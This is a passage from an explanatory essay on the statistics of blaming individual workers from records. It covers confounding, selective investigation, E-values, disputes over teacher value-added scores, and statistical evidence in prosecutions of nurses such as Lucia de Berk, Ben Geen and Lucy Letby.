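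Workers may also have some choice over their task mix. In an experiment reported in *What's in a Queue?* (2026), 100 people worked through a queue of jobs, and 76 of them sometimes cherry-picked and sometimes did not. The same person was 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to cherry-pick within half a minute of a new job's arrival. Workers who pick easy jobs look better on unadjusted rates. Charpentier describes hospitals that similarly admit less serious cases to climb the rankings. Adjusting for difficulty helps to correct for this. But Stoddard and colleagues note that riskier police officers in Chicago may seek out certain assignments, or police more aggressively once there. Adjusting for assignment and activity will then remove some of the risk that comes from the officers themselves.

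### Only the incidents somebody investigated

Selection is a separate problem. It occurs when the way cases enter the records depends on the thing under study. Suppose Dana and her colleague Omar each packed 1,000 parcels of the same kind, and each had 40 breakages, 20 of them caused by poor packing. Because Dana has been flagged, the depot investigates all 40 of her breakages but only 10 of Omar's, picked at random. The files will show about 20 packing faults for Dana and 5 for Omar. The same distortion affected the night nurses whom the hospital's model flagged more often.

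Dividing by the number of investigations corrects this, since half of each packer's investigated breakages were packing faults. But suppose supervisors open a file on Omar only when the packing looks obviously bad. Nine of his 10 files might then record a packing fault, and at 90% he would look much worse than Dana at 50%, even though the two are equally careful. Supervisors open a file either because the packer was flagged or because the packing looked bad, so the files on unflagged packers tend to contain worse-looking cases.

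Adjusting for the wrong variable can produce the same kind of illusion even when the records are complete. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2023) borrows an abstract example from Cinelli and colleagues, which can be adapted to the depot. Night-shift parcels often leave late because the shift is short-staffed. Storms also delay parcels, as well as damaging them. The packers don't affect the damage, and a plain comparison correctly finds no difference between the shifts. An analyst then adjusts for late departure. Among the late parcels, those from the well-staffed day shift were probably delayed by a storm, so more of them are damaged, and the day packers appear to be at fault.

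The Chicago records also have a selection problem. Between 2010 and 2018, investigators sustained only 3.1% of about 2,900 on-duty complaints a year. Stoddard and colleagues consider whether officers with influential friends escape a finding, which would make their model a "clout predictor". Investigators began to sustain many more complaints in 2017, probably because of body cameras and an overhaul of the agency that investigates complaints. To test for the bias, the researchers trained one model on the earlier records and another on the later ones, then compared the officers each model flagged in 2017. Of the officers flagged only by the later model, 22.1% went on to have recorded misconduct, compared with 6% of those flagged only by the earlier model and 2.9% of all officers.

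The older records had therefore led the model to miss a high-risk group, though its flags still did better than chance. Stoddard and colleagues call the problem "a concern but not a fatal one". However, the test is limited because it checks both models against later findings, so an officer whose connections outlasted the reforms could escape both.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

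Analysts can't adjust for a confounder that wasn't recorded, but they can calculate how strong it would need to be to explain the pattern. This is called sensitivity analysis, and the idea goes back to the dispute over smoking. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) recounts an argument by Cornfield and colleagues: if smokers have nine times the risk of lung cancer, and some hidden trait explains all of the difference, then that trait must be at least nine times more common among smokers than among nonsmokers. No plausible trait differed nearly that much between the two groups.

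VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this into a single figure, the E-value. It starts from a risk ratio (RR), here the damage rate for Dana's parcels divided by the rate for her colleagues' parcels. For a ratio above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, this is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A hidden feature of the parcels could explain the whole doubling if it were 3.41 times as common among Dana's parcels and made damage 3.41 times as likely, but not if both figures were lower.

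The two strengths need not be equal. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that a confounder can inflate a risk ratio by at most

(a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1),

where a is its association with the worker and b its association with the outcome, both as risk ratios. The E-value is the special case in which a and b are equal. To explain away a ratio of 2, a feature that is 4 times as common among Dana's parcels has to make damage at least 3 times as likely, and one that is 2.5 times as common has to make it 6 times as likely. If either figure is 2 or less, the feature cannot do it.

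The confounder at the depot is known, so the limit can be checked. Fragile goods make up 80% of Dana's parcels and 20% of her colleagues', so a is 4. Fragile goods break 9 times as often as standard goods when Dana packs them and 5 times as often when her colleagues do. The formula uses the larger figure, so b is 9. The limit is 36 ÷ 12 = 3, well above the observed 2.06. A manager who didn't know about the glassware could still have calculated an E-value of 3.5 for Dana's ratio and asked whether anything about her work might differ that much.

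Whether 3.41 is high depends on the setting. VanderWeele and Ding discuss a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed ones, after adjustment for family income and several other factors. Its E-value is 7.26. They suppose that parental smoking was twice as common in the formula-fed group and quadrupled the risk, which would lower the ratio only to about 2.4. The same E-value is less reassuring in a workplace, because supervisors deliberately give different work to different people. One packer may get nearly all the glass and one nurse nearly all the dying patients, so associations of 4 or 5 are plausible. Smaller gaps take even less confounding to explain. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives an E-value of 2.36 for a risk ratio of 1.5 and 1.43 for 1.1.

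Allowing for chance also lowers the E-value. VanderWeele and Ding recommend calculating it for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1 as well. Dana's interval runs from about 1.45 to 2.9, and the E-value at 1.45 is about 2.3. VanderWeele and Ding also caution that the E-value covers only confounding. It doesn't account for faulty records or selective investigations, and a confounder strong enough to explain a result may not be the actual explanation.

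The E-value also doesn't identify what the confounder might be. The 2026 study had language models suggest plausible unmeasured confounders as well as calculate E-values. A depot manager can more simply ask Dana what is different about her parcels.

### Handing out the work at random

If the depot assigned parcels by lottery, the arrow from the type of goods to the packer would disappear. About 255 of every 1,000 parcels Dana received would be fragile, the same share as for everyone else. At present breakage rates for each type of goods, she would break about 1.5% of her parcels and her colleagues about 2.0% of theirs, the same figures that standardisation produced. Unlike standardisation, a lottery also balances factors nobody recorded, such as the chandeliers. Education researchers have used random assignment to check teachers' scores.

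A lottery removes bias, but chance still affects the results. Even if Dana's true breakage rate is 1.5% and her colleagues' is 2%, the depot would need roughly 5,700 parcels to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A lottery also prevents the supervisor from assigning the glassware to the best packers, which would be the sensible choice. The depot could reduce this problem by drawing lots for only a small share of the parcels and assigning the rest as before, but it would then wait longer for an answer.

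Sometimes an existing routine does nearly the same job. Ba, Rim and Rivera (2024), in *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests*, study which Chicago officers make arrests that lead to no charge or conviction. They use the department's rotating duty calendar as a source of variation that is plausibly unrelated to the other causes of such arrests. A depot that rotates its packers through the benches on a fixed schedule could compare them similarly, as long as the schedule doesn't always assign the same person to pack glass.

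Packers who can see the queue may still swap their assigned jobs, trading a chandelier for a box of books, so that some again pack more fragile items than others. The depot should therefore record both who was assigned each box and who packed it, and compare breakages by assigned packer. Swaps will make a real difference between packers look smaller in that comparison, but they can't create one where none exists.

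## Testing whether adjustment works: teacher value-added scores

Employers rarely assign work at random, so most of them have to adjust for whatever their records contain, which may not be enough. Economists have tested this kind of adjustment most closely with schoolteachers. Many American school districts rate teachers by their value-added, an estimate of how much each teacher raises pupils' test scores, and some districts have used the ratings in dismissals. Raw test scores have the same fault as Dana's breakage rate, because some teachers get pupils who are already ahead.

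### What the model subtracts

A value-added model predicts how pupils would have scored with an average teacher and attributes the difference to the teacher they had. In a simplified version of the notation that Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, use,

Y = αP + βX + μ + θ + ε.

Y is a pupil's score this year and P is their score last year, both in standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread). Subtracting αP removes what the pupil had already learnt. It also removes much of the family's influence, because children of richer parents tended to score higher last year too. Subtracting βX removes the effect of other recorded characteristics, such as age, absences, special education and the earlier scores of classmates. This leaves the teacher's effect (μ), anything else that affected the whole class (θ), such as a dog barking outside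 during the test, and each pupil's own luck (ε).

Suppose a fourth-grade teacher, Maria, has 25 pupils who score 0.10 below the district average, although their records predicted 0.10 above it, so her class is 0.20 below expectation. Averaging over 25 pupils cancels most of ε but doesn't reduce θ, because a disturbance such as a barking dog affects the whole class. Only more years of data can reduce the effect of θ.

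The adjustment can remove part of the teacher effect it is meant to isolate. If good teachers tend to get pupils with high earlier scores, a comparison across teachers will credit some of the teachers' work to the pupils. To avoid this, Chetty and colleagues estimate α and β by comparing pupils who had the same teacher. This made little difference in their data, where scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.98.

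Maria's score can be wrong because of bias or noise. Suppose her school gives her several hyperactive children every year because it thinks she is good with them, and the records do not show who they are. This biases her score, which will be too low however many years the district averages. The barking dog is noise, which lowers her score one year and not the next.

### Next year's teacher

A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what pupils learnt in fourth grade. Rothstein (2010), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, used this fact to test three common value-added models on data from North Carolina. If a model has properly separated teachers' effects from differences between pupils, a pupil's future teacher should not help to predict the pupil's past gains. All three models failed the test, showing large apparent effects of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains. Evidently schools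 were assigning pupils to classes based on something the models did not account for.

The test does not show how much the sorting distorts a teacher's score. According to Goldhaber and Chaplin's *Assessing the "Rothstein Test"* (2011), Koedel and Betts argue that the sorting may be temporary, with a teacher getting the promising pupils one year and not the next. The error would then be closer to noise than to bias. Chetty and colleagues found the same grouping of pupils by past gains in their data, but it accounted for only about 2% of the predicted differences between teachers.

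### Lotteries and moving teachers

Random assignment offers a more direct test. A district can compute teachers' value-added scores from ordinary years, assign classes by lottery the next year, and see whether those scores predict the new pupils' test results. If teachers rated 0.10 higher raise their new pupils' test scores by 0.10 more, the coefficient is 1 and there is no forecast bias. If the difference is only 0.085, the coefficient is 0.85 and the forecast bias is 15%.

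Kane and Staiger published the results of such an experiment in Los Angeles schools in 2008. *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) reports that the experiment found little sign of bias, and that the larger Measures of Effective Teaching project found the same. But few schools will let researchers assign classes to teachers at random, so the experiments were small. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (Rothstein, 2017) puts their standard errors at 0.2 or more, so even an estimate of 1 would be consistent with a true value of about 0.6. Rothstein's earlier simulations had suggested a range of 0.6 to 1.

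Chetty and colleagues got more precise results by using staff turnover instead of a lottery. Their data covered about 2.5 million pupils and 18 million tests in New York City between 1989 and 2009. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes of equal size, and one teacher is replaced by another whose score, computed from other years, is 0.3 higher. If the scores are unbiased, the average for the whole grade should rise by 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.1 compared with the previous year's fourth-graders. Because the comparison uses the whole grade, it isn't biased by parents getting their children into particular classes, but it would be misleading if the new year's pupils would have done better anyway.

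Teachers move often enough for this to work. Each year 30% of them moved to another grade in the same school, 6% moved to another school in the district and 6% left the district. Across all these changes the coefficient was 0.974, which implies a forecast bias of 2.6%, with a 95% upper limit of 9.1%. When a teacher from the top 5% arrived, the grade's average rose by 0.042, exactly as much as its teachers' average value-added score. The same pupils' scores from the year before barely differed from those of earlier cohorts.

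The forecast bias exceeded 40% when the model left out pupils' earlier test scores, but was about 5% when those scores were the only information it used about pupils. The researchers could not distinguish the 5% from zero. This is encouraging for the method, but schools are unusual in having a measure of each pupil from before the teacher taught them. The depot has no record of how likely each parcel already was to break when it reached Dana.

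### What the two sides still dispute

Rothstein's 2017 paper repeated the turnover analysis in North Carolina and got nearly the same result, a coefficient of 1.03. Rothstein then replaced the pupils' current scores with their scores from the year before they met the new teachers. The coefficient should have been zero but was 0.144, which suggests that better-rated teachers were arriving at the same time as better-prepared pupils.

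Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in a reply also called *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, confirm that the pattern exists in New York but consider it an artefact. A teacher's score comes from tests in other years, some of which also measure the pupils' preparation, so a lucky year can raise both. When they excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the New York figure fell from 0.171 to 0.052, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate of forecast bias hardly moved. Rothstein answers that North Carolina shows a similar pattern for race and eligibility for free lunches, which are not test scores. Chetty and colleagues reply that adjusting for such traits lowers the North Carolina coefficient by only 3.5 percentage points, and that parents' incomes in New York show no such pattern.

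The other disagreement is about teachers who have no score because they appear in the data too briefly, who account for 16% of the New York observations. The original analysis dropped their classes. Rothstein argues that this reintroduces the effects of sorting, since the comparison no longer covers the whole grade. Rothstein's preferred estimates include those classes, treat their teachers as average, and give a coefficient of about 0.85. Chetty and colleagues object that treating these teachers as average introduces its own error, and that grades with complete data show no bias. Rothstein considers those grades, less than a third of the total, too few for a firm conclusion.

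Turnover data alone cannot settle the dispute, because each way of handling the missing teachers rests on an assumption that nobody can check. Rothstein cites outside evidence from a study by Angrist, Hull and colleagues, which used school admission lotteries to test value-added scores for schools instead of teachers. Its coefficient was 0.86, with a standard error of 0.08, and a more powerful version of the test rejected the hypothesis that the scores were unbiased. This suggests a modest bias, although schools may differ from teachers.

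The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Rothstein calls the turnover method "a major advance in the field" and says the bias is smaller than people might have feared. Chetty and colleagues point out that by every estimate at least 86% of the differences in teachers' scores reflect real effects on pupils. They also concede that their method does not measure bias in individual teachers' scores. In 2013 they thought such bias unlikely if the forecasts were right on average. In their reply, they say this bias could be larger than Rothstein suggests, even if forecast bias is smaller than their own estimate.

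That can happen because forecast bias is an average. If sorting tends to raise weak teachers' scores and lower strong teachers' scores, the errors can offset each other in the forecasts while leaving many individuals with the wrong score. Rothstein calculates that a coefficient of 0.85 implies errors whose variance is 18% of the variance of teachers' real effects, if the errors are unrelated to those effects. If the two are negatively correlated, as a study of North Carolina found, the figure is about a third.

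(None of them were bystanders. Chetty and Rothstein both gave evidence in *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit over teachers' job protections, Rothstein for the defence. The Houston school district retained Friedman as an expert witness when its teachers sued over their scores. Rothstein had also refereed the original papers.)

### Following pupils into adulthood

An unbiased score could still measure something unimportant, such as skill at drilling pupils for the test. Chetty and colleagues therefore linked school records to tax records in a companion paper. In Rothstein's reproduction of their results, one year with a teacher one standard deviation better raised a pupil's chance of being in college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points and earnings at age 28 by about $350 a year.

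Rothstein doubts that the teachers caused all of this, because highly rated teachers also tend to have more advantaged pupils. North Carolina's data stop at the end of high school but record whether pupils planned to go to college. In the turnover comparison, a better teacher raised that share by 0.61 points. Adjusting for the pupils' earlier scores reduced this to 0.41 (standard error 0.24), which is not distinguishable from zero. Chetty and colleagues consider that adjustment invalid for the same reason as before, and say the North Carolina sample is too small to rule out effects larger than New York's. They are probably right about the sample, since such an imprecise estimate is hardly evidence of no effect. They accept that their simpler comparisons, which do not use turnover, rest on a strong assumption about what they had adjusted for.

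### Teachers and their pupils' height

Bitler and colleagues ran standard value-added models with pupils' height, which teachers cannot affect, in place of test scores. New York's schools measure height every year, which gave the researchers data on about 360,000 fourth- and fifth-graders. A fourth-grade teacher one standard deviation above average appeared to add about two-thirds of an inch to pupils' height. This effect was 0.22 standard deviations of height, compared with 0.29 standard deviations of test scores for maths and 0.26 for reading.

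Sorting does not seem to explain the height "effects". About 65% of the schools grouped fourth-graders into classes by earlier maths scores, but only about 10% appeared to group them by height, and chance alone would produce 5%. Luck in which teachers got fast-growing children was not the main cause either. When the researchers shuffled pupils among teachers at random, 499 times, the spread of the effects averaged only about 0.05. Something was affecting whole classes at once, and it might have been the way they were measured. If one class kept their shoes on, all of them would seem to have grown. But the same pattern appeared in a national survey that used trained measurers.

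The apparent effect on height, whatever its cause, did not last. A teacher whose pupils grew a lot one year was no more likely to have fast-growing pupils the next, whereas the correlation between a teacher's maths effects from one year to the next was between 0.44 and 0.59. When the researchers used several years of data to separate lasting teacher effects from one-off class effects, the height effects fell to zero or to no more than chance would produce. The effects on maths and reading shrank but remained.

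This is good evidence that some models count noise as a teacher effect, but weaker evidence that the maths scores are free of bias, because schools rarely sort pupils by height. About a third of the schools kept giving the same teachers pupils with similar maths scores, and an error from that sorting would persist from year to year, as real skill does.

### How shrinkage treats noise

Statisticians deal with noise by pulling each score towards the average. The shrinkage factor that Bitler and colleagues give for a teacher with n pupils is

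T ÷ (T + C + S/n),

where T is the variance of lasting teacher effects, C the variance of one-off class effects and S the variance of individual pupils' luck. If nearly all the variation comes from teachers, the factor is close to 1 and the score hardly moves. If most of it is noise, the factor is close to 0.

Suppose T is 0.02, C is 0.015 and S is 0.25. For Maria's 25 pupils, S/n is 0.01, so the factor is 0.02 ÷ 0.045, or 0.44, and her score of −0.20 becomes −0.09. One year of data is not enough to separate T from C, so a model that uses only one year counts both as teaching. Its factor is (0.02 + 0.015) ÷ 0.045, or 0.78, and Maria's score becomes −0.16. The height "effects" arose in the same way.

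Shrinkage gives the best single guess, but that guess can still be far off. With these figures, the 95% range for Maria's true effect runs from about −0.30 to +0.12, so she may well be better than average. If teachers have equally large classes and equally long records, shrinkage multiplies all their scores by the same number, so their order doesn't change and the same people remain in the bottom tenth. Shrinkage mainly protects teachers with few pupils, whose scores are the most likely to be extreme by luck.

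### Who is really in the bottom tenth

The invented factor of 0.44 is close to the real one. In New York, the correlation between an elementary teacher's maths results in one year and the next was 0.43, and for results seven years apart it was 0.25. Bitler and colleagues cite correlations from 0.18 to 0.64 in other studies. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.43 means only about 28% of the teachers in the bottom tenth one year will be in it again the next.

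Rothstein estimates how often a district would misclassify teachers if it singled out the lowest-scoring tenth. With a coefficient of 0.85 and no noise, more than a quarter of the teachers in that group would not belong there. With realistic noise and three years of data, the share is nearly half. Noise accounts for most of these errors. With the same noise and three years of data but no bias, about 42% would still be in the wrong group, rising to about 59% if the district used a single year.

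The typical mistake is to rank a mediocre teacher, rather than a good one, among the very worst. With no bias and three years of data, only about 1% of teachers ranked in the bottom tenth would be better than average, though this would rise to about 9% with a single year of data.

A district that replaced the whole group with average teachers could therefore expect test scores to rise, and it would be right to check first whether the forecasts were accurate on average. Chetty and colleagues defend the scores mainly on this ground. They argue that for a policy that selects teachers by their scores, it hardly matters whether 86% or 96% of the differences are real. But a principal who tells Maria that she is among the worst tenth of teachers in the district is making a claim about her. If based on three years of scores, that claim would be wrong almost as often as right, and perfecting the adjustment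 for her pupils would not improve those odds much.

### The scores that districts use

Bitler and colleagues report that in the 2015–16 school year, 36 of the 46 states introducing new teacher evaluations included value-added or a similar measure of pupils' progress. That count is ten years old, and it does not show how much the scores counted in any decision. Brookings' *Can a teacher really impact student height?* lists pay and retention among the decisions the scores inform.

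Districts seldom use the models that have done best in the tests. Rothstein notes that official models generally adjust for fewer characteristics than the one Chetty and colleagues tested, though that may matter little as long as they include earlier test scores. How the models handle noise matters more. Bitler and colleagues found that models used outside research rarely separate lasting effects from one-off ones, partly because doing so requires several years of data and partly because officials want to know how a teacher did this year. High stakes may also make the scores worse, since a teacher who knows that certain pupils will lower the score has a reason to refuse their class.

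## Clusters of deaths around one nurse

Prosecutors have sometimes drawn a similar inference about nurses from the number of patients who died or collapsed during their shifts. These cases rest on rosters and incident counts, not machine learning, but they are relevant because courts and statisticians have examined in unusual detail how such records are used to blame one worker. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, cites a review of such prosecutions, which found that the suspect's presence when patients died was by far the most common evidence.

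### Lucia de Berk

Lucia de Berk was a nurse at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. Colleagues had gossiped for months about her difficult childhood and striking personality before a child in her care died suddenly in September 2001. The hospital immediately announced that the death was completely unexpected. Officials then identified eight other deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious, and investigators linked her to more at her previous workplaces.

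*Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021) describes the roster data. At the children's hospital, incidents occurred in eight of 1,029 shifts over nearly a year, and de Berk worked all eight. Several years earlier, she had worked on two wards at the Red Cross Hospital. On one, she worked a single shift in four months, and one of the ward's five incidents happened during it. On the other, she worked a sixth of the shifts, and about a third of the 14 incidents happened during them.

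Henk Elffers, a criminologist trained as a statistician, told the court that the probability of so many incidents occurring on de Berk's shifts by chance was 1 in 342 million. In 2003 the court convicted her of four murders and three attempted murders and sentenced her to life in prison. In 2004 an appeal court found her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders.

The appeal judges wrote that statistical calculations had played no part in their verdict. They relied on toxicological evidence that de Berk had poisoned one patient, and accepted weaker evidence for the others because they took the first murder as proven. Gill and colleagues argue that the raw counts had influenced the medical evidence anyway, since experts classified incidents as inexplicable partly because de Berk had been present.

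In 2006, the doctor Metta de Noo and her brother, the philosopher Ton Derksen, publicly challenged the conviction. Richard Gill, who worked on both of these papers, joined their campaign. The toxicological argument eventually failed, and a court acquitted de Berk in 2010. According to Gill and colleagues, the judges at the retrial praised the nurses for trying to save patients whose lives had been shortened by medical errors.

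### How the figure reached 1 in 342 million

Elffers's figure is the product of three p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. The roster data show roughly where each came from. On the ward where de Berk worked one of about 366 shifts, the chance that her shift would contain one of the five incidents was 5 ÷ 366, or 1 in 73. On the other Red Cross ward, a nurse who works a sixth of the shifts has about a 7% chance of being present at five or more of 14 incidents. The p-value for the children's hospital must therefore have been about 1 in 330,000.

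Multiplying the three p-values was a mistake, because a product of p-values is not itself a p-value. A nurse who had worked on 20 wards, with an ordinary p-value of 0.5 on each, would get a product of about 1 in a million. A longer career would therefore make a nurse look guiltier. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, accounts for how many are being combined and gives about 1 in 1.6 million for the same three.

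That probability is still tiny, but the calculation also wrongly assumed that incidents were equally likely on every shift and with every innocent nurse. Deaths are more common at some times of day, so the confounding that affected Dana's parcels can also affect a nurse's shifts. Nurses also influence the recorded time of death. Green and colleagues explain that a conscientious nurse checks patients more often, notices a death sooner, arrives early and leaves late, so more deaths fall within that nurse's shifts. De Berk's managers had rated her excellent and given her harder tasks. At about the same time, the hospital began moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward.

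A simplified calculation shows how much such differences matter. Suppose that a nurse would be expected to be present at three incidents, given the shifts worked, but is present at 14, which is about De Berk's total across the three wards. If all innocent nurses have the same expected number, the probability that a given nurse is present at 14 or more is about 1 in 290,000. Suppose instead that the expected number varies between innocent nurses and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of three, so that many nurses are below the average and a few are far above it. The probability is then (3/4)^14, or about 1 in 56. With variation half as large, it is about 1 in 1,000.

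The answer therefore depends heavily on how much innocent nurses differ from one another, and the court's calculation set that variation to zero. Green and colleagues report that statisticians criticised the model, the way the p-values were combined and the biased collection of incidents, and that the probability of an innocent nurse having a record like hers may have been as high as 1 in 25. At that rate, about four in every 100 innocent nurses would have such a record.

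### The prosecutor's fallacy

Even a correct p-value does not give the probability that a nurse is innocent. Treating it as if it did is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if the nurse is innocent with the probability that the nurse is innocent given the evidence. These two probabilities can differ greatly, just as most four-legged animals are not dogs even though most dogs have four legs.

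Suppose a country has 2 million nurses, one of whom is murdering patients. The murderer is certain to have a striking cluster of deaths, while each innocent nurse has a one-in-a-million chance of having an equally striking one. About two innocent nurses will then have such a cluster, along with the murderer. If the police know nothing about a nurse except the cluster, the probability that the nurse is innocent is about two in three. A prosecutor who puts that probability at one in a million understates it by a factor of more than 600,000.

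The cluster is still very strong evidence, since it raises the probability of guilt from one in 2 million to one in three. But the base rate of guilt is far lower here than for drug theft. If an innocent nurse had a one in 25 chance of such a cluster, about 80,000 innocent nurses would have one.

A one-in-a-million misfortune is much less surprising when it could happen to anybody than when it happens to a person chosen in advance. The fallacy is tempting because attention usually falls on a single nurse. Green and colleagues give the example of 1,000 events scattered at random over a year. The chance that a particular day has eight or more is under 1%, but the chance that at least one day does is over 93%. A hospital that investigates a nurse because of a cluster has in effect searched all its nurses for the most unusual record, so a p-value calculated as if the nurse had been chosen in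 advance will be far too small.

Jane Bolding, an intensive-care nurse in Maryland, was the primary nurse during 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist testified that the odds of this happening by chance were about one in 100 trillion. Nobody had seen Bolding inject a patient with the potassium chloride she had allegedly used, and the court excluded a confession that detectives had obtained illegally during a 23-hour interrogation. In 1988 the judge acquitted her, finding that the prosecution had at most placed her at the scene.

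### Whether anyone did anything wrong

In most murder trials, everyone agrees that somebody killed the victim, and the dispute is over who did it. Green and colleagues stress that in cases against nurses and doctors, it may also be uncertain whether anyone killed the patients. Sick people die in hospitals, often without warning, and doctors can't always establish the cause afterwards.

Investigators who consider only murder and coincidence will take any evidence against coincidence as evidence of murder. In the invented country, suppose ten wards have each had a striking cluster for some innocent but undiscovered reason, such as a faulty product or a change in admissions, and each cluster seems to centre on one nurse. There are now 13 such nurses, and the probability that a given one is the murderer is 1 in 13. Even if better statistics ruled out chance completely, that probability would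 rise only to 1 in 11.

Such causes can be hard to find. A cluster of deaths on a neonatal ward in Toronto led to suspicion of a nurse, and researchers discovered only later that new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. In another case, a statistician worked out when deaths began to rise on an English neonatal ward, and a neonatologist recognised the date as the day the hospital had changed its milk formula supplier.

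Medical evidence of a crime can also depend on statistics. Green and colleagues describe a recent case in which a court sentenced a nurse to life in prison because a dead patient's eye contained more potassium than a pathologist had predicted from the time since death. The prediction used an unrepresentative sample and had no margin of error. With a proper margin, the patient's level was within normal variation, and a second court acquitted the nurse.

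### How suspicion changes the count

The number of "suspicious" deaths depends on someone's judgment about which deaths to include. In one experiment that Green and colleagues describe, forensic pathologists read the same autopsy findings about a dead child. They were more likely to call the death a homicide if they believed the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if they believed the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Some commentators defend this as a proper use of relevant information, but if pathologists similarly consider that a patient was in the care of a suspected killer, the resulting count is not independent evidence against the suspect.

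Suppose that 100 patients die on a ward, 20 of them during the shifts of a nurse who works a fifth of the time and has harmed none of them. Reviewers who don't know who was on duty might find 10% of the deaths suspicious, which would be two of the nurse's and eight of the others, in proportion to the nurse's hours. Reviewers who know the nurse is under suspicion might call 30% of the nurse's deaths suspicious, for fear of missing a victim, and only 5% of the others. They would then count six suspicious deaths on the nurse's shifts and four on the rest. A death would appear six times as likely to be suspicious if the nurse was there, even though the roster is accurate and every reviewer acted in good faith.

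The distortion is greatest when investigators look only at the suspect's shifts. Gill and colleagues argue that this happened to Ben Geen, an English nurse convicted in 2006 of two murders and 15 counts of grievous bodily harm. Over one weekend in February 2004, a hospital team reviewed more than 30 files of patients treated while Geen was on duty and selected 18 for the police. The team had access to 4,000 patient records but did not look for similar cases when Geen was off duty. Geen was working double shifts at the time and often filled in for colleagues. The prosecution also had other evidence, including a syringe containing a muscle relaxant that Geen was carrying when police met him at the hospital, and traces of the same type of drug in a patient's samples.

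Gill and colleagues consider the conviction unsafe. The trial judge refused to let a statistician testify about how the team had selected the cases, ruling that the written evidence was merely common sense. The judge seems to have overestimated common sense. Most people can see that a team should not count only one nurse's incidents, but it is harder to see how much difference a shift in reviewers' thresholds can make.

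### What the statisticians recommend

Green and colleagues' main remedy is blinding, which means that specialists record their conclusions before seeing information that might bias them. A lead investigator would know the whole case and decide what needs examining. The toxicologists would receive the samples and the pathologists the medical findings, but neither group would know whether the suspect had access to the patient. Some pathologists object that they need the full context to determine a cause of death. Green and colleagues reply that the court will consider the suspect's access separately, so it would count that evidence twice if the pathologist had already allowed for it.

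They also recommend that investigators:

- list every factor that might have raised the death rate, including changes in patients, staffing and transfer policies, before calculating how unlikely the deaths were;
- take advice from experts who are independent of the hospital, because its managers may find a murderous employee easier to accept than a failure of their own;
- have a statistician with experience of medical data choose the periods to compare, and be cautious about death rates over short periods;
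- look for other kinds of evidence, such as a motive or signs of a lethal injection, and count a thorough but fruitless search in the suspect's favour.

Blinding the pathologists will not help if the list of cases they receive is already biased, so they would need a sample that includes deaths from other nurses' shifts.

### Harold Shipman

Sometimes the suspicion is correct. In 2000 a jury convicted Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, of murdering 15 patients, and investigators suspect he may have killed as many as 250. Other doctors had noticed an unusually high death rate among his patients, but when the police investigated in 1998, they found too little evidence to bring charges. They later learned of wills altered in Shipman's favour, and when they investigated further, they found that he had given healthy patients lethal doses of sedatives and falsified their medical records to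 make them look ill.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues argued in 2003 that routine monitoring of death rates would have raised the alarm years earlier. One method, the sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running score of how much better a doctor's record fits a raised death rate than a normal one. To look for a doubled rate, the monitor adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the score for each death and subtracts the number of deaths expected. If ten deaths a year are expected among a doctor's patients, a year with ten deaths lowers the score by 3.1 and a year with 20 raises it by 3.9.

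A lower alarm threshold catches a high death rate sooner but raises more false alarms. At a threshold of 6.9, the doctor with 20 deaths a year would trigger an alarm in the second year. A doctor with a normal death rate would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever triggering one, but a country with 30,000 such doctors could still expect up to 30 false alarms. In practice there may be more, because the expected number of deaths doesn't account for all the differences between doctors' patients. For example, a doctor who looks after several nursing homes will have many deaths.

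Retrospective monitoring raised an alarm about Shipman, but it also raised alarms about 11 other doctors, and those were probably false. If so, only one alarm in 12 was correct. That rate would easily justify discreet checks of all 12 doctors' medical records, since each check could save many lives, but it would be very poor grounds for arresting them. The deaths justified looking for the evidence that convicted Shipman, but a conviction still required that evidence.

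### Lucy Letby

Juries in 2023 and 2024 convicted Lucy Letby, a neonatal nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. The convictions stand, and Letby is serving 15 whole-life terms. The prosecution showed jurors a chart on which Letby was on duty at every incident listed. Critics argue that the choice of incidents was biased and that the chart left out other deaths on the unit. Defenders of the verdicts reply that the case did not depend on the chart, because the prosecution also relied on medical experts, blood tests presented as evidence of insulin poisoning, and Letby's own notes. Other medical experts dispute that evidence. Lady Justice Thirlwall's public inquiry into the hospital reported on 15 September 2026. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry*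 (2026), Thirlwall said reviewing the convictions was not part of the inquiry's role, and concluded that earlier action would have saved some babies. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends immediate action whenever staff raise a suspicion of deliberate harm in good faith, even if they are unsure. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the Court of Appeal, is still reviewing the convictions. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that Letby's lawyers asked the commission in November to consider undisclosed information about a prosecution expert. At the commission's direction, London's Metropolitan Police opened a formal investigation on 21 August into one aspect of the original case. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*, from early December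 2026, reports that officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from the witness's evidence at trial.

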